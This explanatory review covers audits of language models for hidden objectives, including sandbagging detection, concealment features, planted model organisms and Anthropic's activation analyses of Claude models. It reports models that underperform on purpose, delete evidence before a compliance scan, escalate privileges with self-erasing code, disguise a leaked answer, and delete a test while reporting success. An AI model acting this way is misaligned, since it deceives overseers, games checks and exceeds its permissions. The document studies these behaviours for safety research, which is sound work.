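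In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbagging models, and cleared only the other sandbagger. The probes correctly indicated deception in one model but also raised false alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell when to trust them.

In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models on a few correct answers. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models, which exposed the one they had missed. But some benign models improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible underperformance, whether or not they can detect it. That could make ruling it out less important, although underperformance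 that stems from a model's own goals may be harder to remove than underperformance controlled by a password.

The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The method showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the auditors win. The trial game and the final one involved ten models in total and a single team of auditors, so the researchers couldn't estimate general rates of misses or false alarms.

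*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on an easier problem. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to evade an audit, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher then reviewed its reports and transcripts. He identified every model correctly within two hours, without looking at activations.

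The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but these transcripts were easy to miss among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A developer who read only the summary could have cleared a model whose sabotage the agent had recorded. The researcher's perfect score comes from only three saboteurs and two benign models, so the 95% upper limits are 63% for the miss rate and 78% for the false-alarm rate.

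### Forty-three features for concealment

Some evidence for features comes from comparing text in which a model hides its objective with text in which it confesses. Anthropic and its collaborators released a copy of the reward-model experiment based on Llama 3.3 70B, and in May 2026 an independent researcher used it to compare 3,573 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt, one concealing the objective and the other admitting it. The researcher ran each reply through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens and converted the average into the 65,536 features of a public dictionary.

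With so many features, chance alone would produce over 3,000 differences at the usual 5% threshold. The researcher therefore divided 5% by the number of features, to get a threshold of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, and reported that 43 features passed. The signal recurred in another release of the data but didn't appear in a dataset about exploiting reward-model errors, which suggests that it is related to concealment.

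But the signal vanished when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of the final replies. The two conversations in each pair share a prompt, which dilutes the difference between them. An auditor who doesn't know which part of a long transcript to examine would have the same problem.

The features may also reflect an evasive style more than a hidden objective. One is often active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on compliments such as "That's an excellent question" before a vague answer. The second feature also showed a difference in the original Llama model, which had no planted objective, though it was about half as large. The published code also gives the model only the reply, not the question, so the features were measured while the model processed evasive text rather than while it was generating an answer that might conceal something.

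One of the five example features listed as passing the threshold has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above it. More importantly, an auditor can't tell from an average difference across thousands of replies how often a feature would detect a single case of concealment. The study reports neither recall nor a false-alarm rate, and the researcher does not claim that the features cause the concealment.

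### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. This can leave unusually clear traces in the model's activations. In some fine-tuned models, amplifying the average change that fine-tuning caused in the activations makes the planted behaviour appear in answers to unrelated questions. The effect is weaker if the training data also include unrelated material.

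*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tests how much the method of planting a quirk matters for identifying it. The researchers made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that read or alter activations.

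In most cases, the easiest and hardest versions of the same quirk still differed substantially in how hard they were to read. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training, often produced versions that were harder to read. Quirks were generally even harder to read when the researchers passed them on by training a second model on the first one's answers. The other methods did not rank consistently across quirks, tools and models. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, but found so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

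An auditor's success rate on a planted flaw therefore may not apply even to the same flaw planted in another way. The experiment used models with only about a billion parameters, so the differences could be smaller or larger in current models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a planted model's activations and reasoning look natural before using it as a test. This check could exclude unrealistically easy cases, but it can't show that the remaining cases resemble flaws nobody has found.

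Planted flaws can also be too hard to find, as Shlegeris warned in 2023. Taylor and colleagues let their red team train underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning trace.

The auditors' situation was also unrealistic. The teams in Marks and colleagues' study knew that the model had a flaw and saw an example of it, so they had good reason to keep searching until they found the cause. Auditors ordinarily don't know whether there is a flaw to find, so if they find nothing, they have to decide when to stop.

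Some models in *AuditBench* had an unintended flaw. After finishing their reply, they went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of finished audits, about a fifth of which contained the flaw. They traced it to a bug in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The flaw was visible in the text, so finding it is weak evidence about hidden objectives, but it shows that a model built with one known flaw can have others.

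In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched language models for unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, and explained it by editing prompts and observing what changed. Agents with tools that read activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that read only the transcript. This suggests that the tools' weak performance in *AuditBench* isn't just a result of how the flaws in its models were made.

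The main argument for planting flaws is that researchers then know what auditors should find. Nobody has a confirmed collection of models that developed a hidden objective by themselves, so without planted flaws there would be no way to measure how often auditors miss one. These tests are more informative when a tool fails than when it succeeds. If a tool misses easy planted flaws, its failure to find a flaw in another model is weak evidence that the model has none, but a tool that finds them may only be detecting traces of the fine-tuning used to plant them.

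## Looking inside Claude models before release

A new model has no planted flaw that its developer can use to check an audit. Since September 2025, Anthropic has nevertheless searched the activations of new Claude models and published results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany the models. Much of this work concerns two things the models may not mention in writing: that a scenario looks like a test, and that an action breaks the rules.

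### Features that grew during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They compared the final model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For several sets of prompts, they listed the features whose average activity had increased most.

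Many of these features concerned formatting, such as colons in structured data. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the lists also included features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The model often wrote that it was being tested, so these features might have reflected only its own words. But when the researchers measured the features on one set of scenarios before the model had written anything, two of the four were still in the top ten.

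A second method exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. A model picks each token using a list of scores, which the researchers replaced with

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

where "new" and "old" are the two models' scores for the same token. With α set to 1, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one example it did so where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 hadn't, which suggests that the ordinary model had the information without writing it down.

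The comparison of features over training found no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic called the experiments "far from airtight" and said that this absence didn't conclusively rule out strategic deception. A feature equally active in both versions of the model wouldn't appear in a list of changes. Averaging over tokens can also hide brief activity, as it did for Google's simplest probe on long prompts.

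### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Sonnet 4.5 rarely misbehaved when it wrote that it was being tested. As with Astra, researchers could discard those runs, but not runs in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it. This unstated recognition might also have affected its behaviour.

Anthropic chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were dictionary features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for a sentence about a real scenario from those for a matching sentence about a fictional one. The researchers then pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token.

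| Scenarios | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with a direction suppressed | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4, normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

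In made-up scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Steering it away from ten random features had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the misbehaviour.

In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been passing a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is due, but the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without the deletion being recorded. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete anything. When the researchers suppressed a direction representing being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, so anyone who discarded only the runs that mentioned one would have kept that refusal as evidence of good behaviour.

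The results also show how a correct statistical bound can mislead. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 3%. Suppressing the most effective direction raised the rate to 8% or 9%. The bound applies to the model's behaviour in scenarios it mostly recognises as tests, and more scenarios of the same kind would tighten the bound without showing how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

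Anthropic couldn't rule out another explanation, that some of the directions also carry information about ethical behaviour. If so, suppressing them would directly weaken the model's ethical restraint. Anthropic thought this less likely because neither the feature labels nor the prompt pairs referred to good or bad conduct. It suspected instead that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles. When suppression did cause misbehaviour, the model mostly followed harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios rather than pursuing its own aims.

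Even with suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than older Claude models did without it. This supports the claim that it had improved, but doing no worse than an older model is a low standard for deciding that a behaviour is absent.

The same features were poor detectors. The researchers used the activity of the four original features to predict which of 1,000 ordinary runs of an earlier version of the model would go wrong. Among runs that didn't mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. So even when forcing a feature up or down changes the model's behaviour, an auditor can learn little from that feature's activity in a particular transcript.

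### Rule-breaking in Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to monitor training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, describes the procedure. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on the task, and flagged a training transcript if a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model being trained was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

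The percentile fixes the initial false-alarm rate at roughly 1% per feature if the reference set is representative and harmless. It doesn't determine recall, which depends on how strongly the features respond to real cases. The procedure did find problems. In one run, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for the criteria that would decide its score. In another, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active while it planned this. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never used the features as a direct training signal.

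The most serious episodes came from earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic's staff were already using. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In a written comment, the model gave a plausible reason for the erasure, which was to keep later file comparisons clean. The text alone was ambiguous, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the same time, which added evidence about the model's motive.

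In a second episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to an estimation task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. The features added less here because the model wrote in its trace that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so someone reading the trace could have caught the deception.

An active feature for secrecy also doesn't establish that the model represents its action as wrong. In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, and the model left a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but another method for examining the model's internals suggested that the model represented this workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as tracking the act of getting around a check,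 not a judgement that doing so is wrong.

In one case where the model was searching for login credentials, researchers adjusted a feature for unsafe and risky code. Suppressing the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. High activity in such a feature may therefore come just before a refusal.

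Features with harmless labels can also contribute to dangerous behaviour. When researchers amplified directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without authorisation. Amplifying frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, and Anthropic found these results somewhat unexpected. An auditor choosing which features to monitor by their labels would probably have included paranoia and left out calm.

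### Turning activations into words

The other internal method was an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to summarize the meaning of a single token's activation. The method is related to the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, but Anthropic trained its version without supervision. A verbalizer doesn't need a feature for each concept, and it can describe a combination of concepts, such as "cleanup to avoid detection" for the self-erasing code.

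Anthropic used the verbalizer on a training task that forbade macros, which are small programs that automate steps. Mythos Preview used macros anyway. At the top of its script it set a variable called No_macro_used to True and never used it again. The verbalizer described this as a signal to potential checkers and a trick to hide the script's intent. The model's own text contained no reasoning about how anyone would grade the work.

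In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens and included a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The model's text didn't mention grading. Anthropic didn't test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did in either case.

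A verbalizer may also state something that the activation does not contain. Anthropic warns, for instance, that it can invent details of the conversation. The problem is harder to dismiss when the verbalizer describes a suspicion. One of Anthropic's tests involves a conversation about buying enriched uranium on an illegal website. The activation will contain information about both the uranium and the website, and the verbalizer, which is itself a version of Claude, might conclude from this alone that the scene is a safety test. It would then report its own inference as the other model's.

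Anthropic regards a description as solid evidence if the same concept recurs, especially at several tokens. Repetition guards against random invention, but it is less useful against a faulty inference, because the facts that prompted the inference at one token are probably still present at the next.

A comparison with real use provides better evidence. In 465 transcripts of staff using Claude for coding, the verbalizer's descriptions indicated an unmentioned suspicion of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%). The verbalizer clearly doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately. But ordinary coding work rarely resembles a safety test, so this result can't show whether the suspicion reported in a test-like scene is Claude's or was added by the verbalizer. Anthropic acknowledged that the rate of spurious detections might be higher in high-stakes conversations.

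The researchers also built a simple probe from prompts that did or didn't describe a situation as a test. The probe was noisy and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, although both flagged some of the same transcripts. A more direct check of the verbalizer would compare activations from pairs of nearly identical scenes where independent evidence indicates that the model suspects a test in only one. The verbalizer should then report suspicion only for that scene.

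### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

Subject to these reservations, the verbalizer gave Anthropic its first estimate of how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The researchers applied it to the token just before each reply in their automated behavioural tests, after removing scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. About 83% of replies showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually did not mention in writing.

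A conversation contains many replies, so the share of conversations with at least one sign of unwritten awareness was higher, at about 29%. The share was over half for complete investigations, which can include several conversations. Some of this may come from debriefings at the end that discuss testing more openly. All of these figures depend on a description of one token per reply, so they could miss cases where the model considered the possibility of a test only in the middle of a reply.

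Suppressing test recognition had a modest effect on an early version of Mythos Preview. The model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of Anthropic's report on a later model, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in that model than in earlier ones, and Anthropic hadn't fully resolved the finding before release.

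Anthropic had another reason to look beyond the written reasoning: it disclosed that a training incident might have inadvertently influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning text. It still found the text generally legible and predictive of the model's actions. In June 2026, Anthropic described the reasoning of a successor, Claude Mythos 5, as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic reported that its internal analyses again indicated that the model recognised reckless actions as transgressive while taking them, and that it didn't always mention its awareness of tests and graders.

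### The weight of internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic's policy includes a formal category of "rule-out" evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities. If a model scores below a threshold on a set of biology tasks, for example, the company concludes that it lacks that capability. Tests of this kind determined which safeguards Anthropic applied to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had no comparable threshold for any feature that would let it declare a model free of hidden motives.

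Before letting staff use the first deployable version of Mythos Preview as a coding agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours running about a dozen quick assessments, including an automated audit with test recognition suppressed. They found no coherent misaligned goals, and staff began using the model. The worst behaviour, including the cover-ups, was discovered only in later use. Anthropic acknowledged that the review had missed it, and blamed the short time, the lack of very long tasks and the small number of testers. This is a rare case where a clean result could be checked against what the model did in real use. The finding about goals may have been correct, since Anthropic attributes the later incidents to reckless attempts at completing users' tasks, but the review didn't rule out concealment.

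Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for its previous models. The rating drew on behavioural tests, monitoring of staff use and outside testing as well as analysis of the model's internals, so no one can say how much the features contributed. Later ratings suggest the contribution was small. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic describing its assessment of Opus 4.8 as unchanged from those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so the troubling suppression result in Opus 4.7 had not changed the rating.

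Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had also rated very low. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic raised its risk estimate from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating thus changed because of what models had done, not because of a finding from their activations.

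### What Anthropic infers from a missing signal

Anthropic mostly uses internal signals as warnings. When a feature is active, Anthropic inspects a transcript, repairs a training task or qualifies a reassuring test score. In a few places, it also treats a missing or infrequent signal as reassuring.

In the broadest example, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested, without writing it down, in 29% of conversations. Anthropic considered this low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in extreme situations. This assumes that in the other 71% the model behaved much as it would in real use. The argument therefore depends on what share of the conversations with hidden awareness the verbalizer detected. If it detected only half of them and raised no false alarms, the true figure would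 be about 58%.

The episode with the leaked answer is a smaller example. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the database search that exposed the answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. That is probably right, since the model was working on an unrelated problem at the time. But in the run where the model deleted a test file, the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader, although the verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned graders. They trusted the verbalizer in that case and suggested that the dictionary might be too small to have learned the feature. The dictionary could lack a feature for intent for the same reason, so the lack of active concerning features during the database search is weaker evidence of an accident than it seems.
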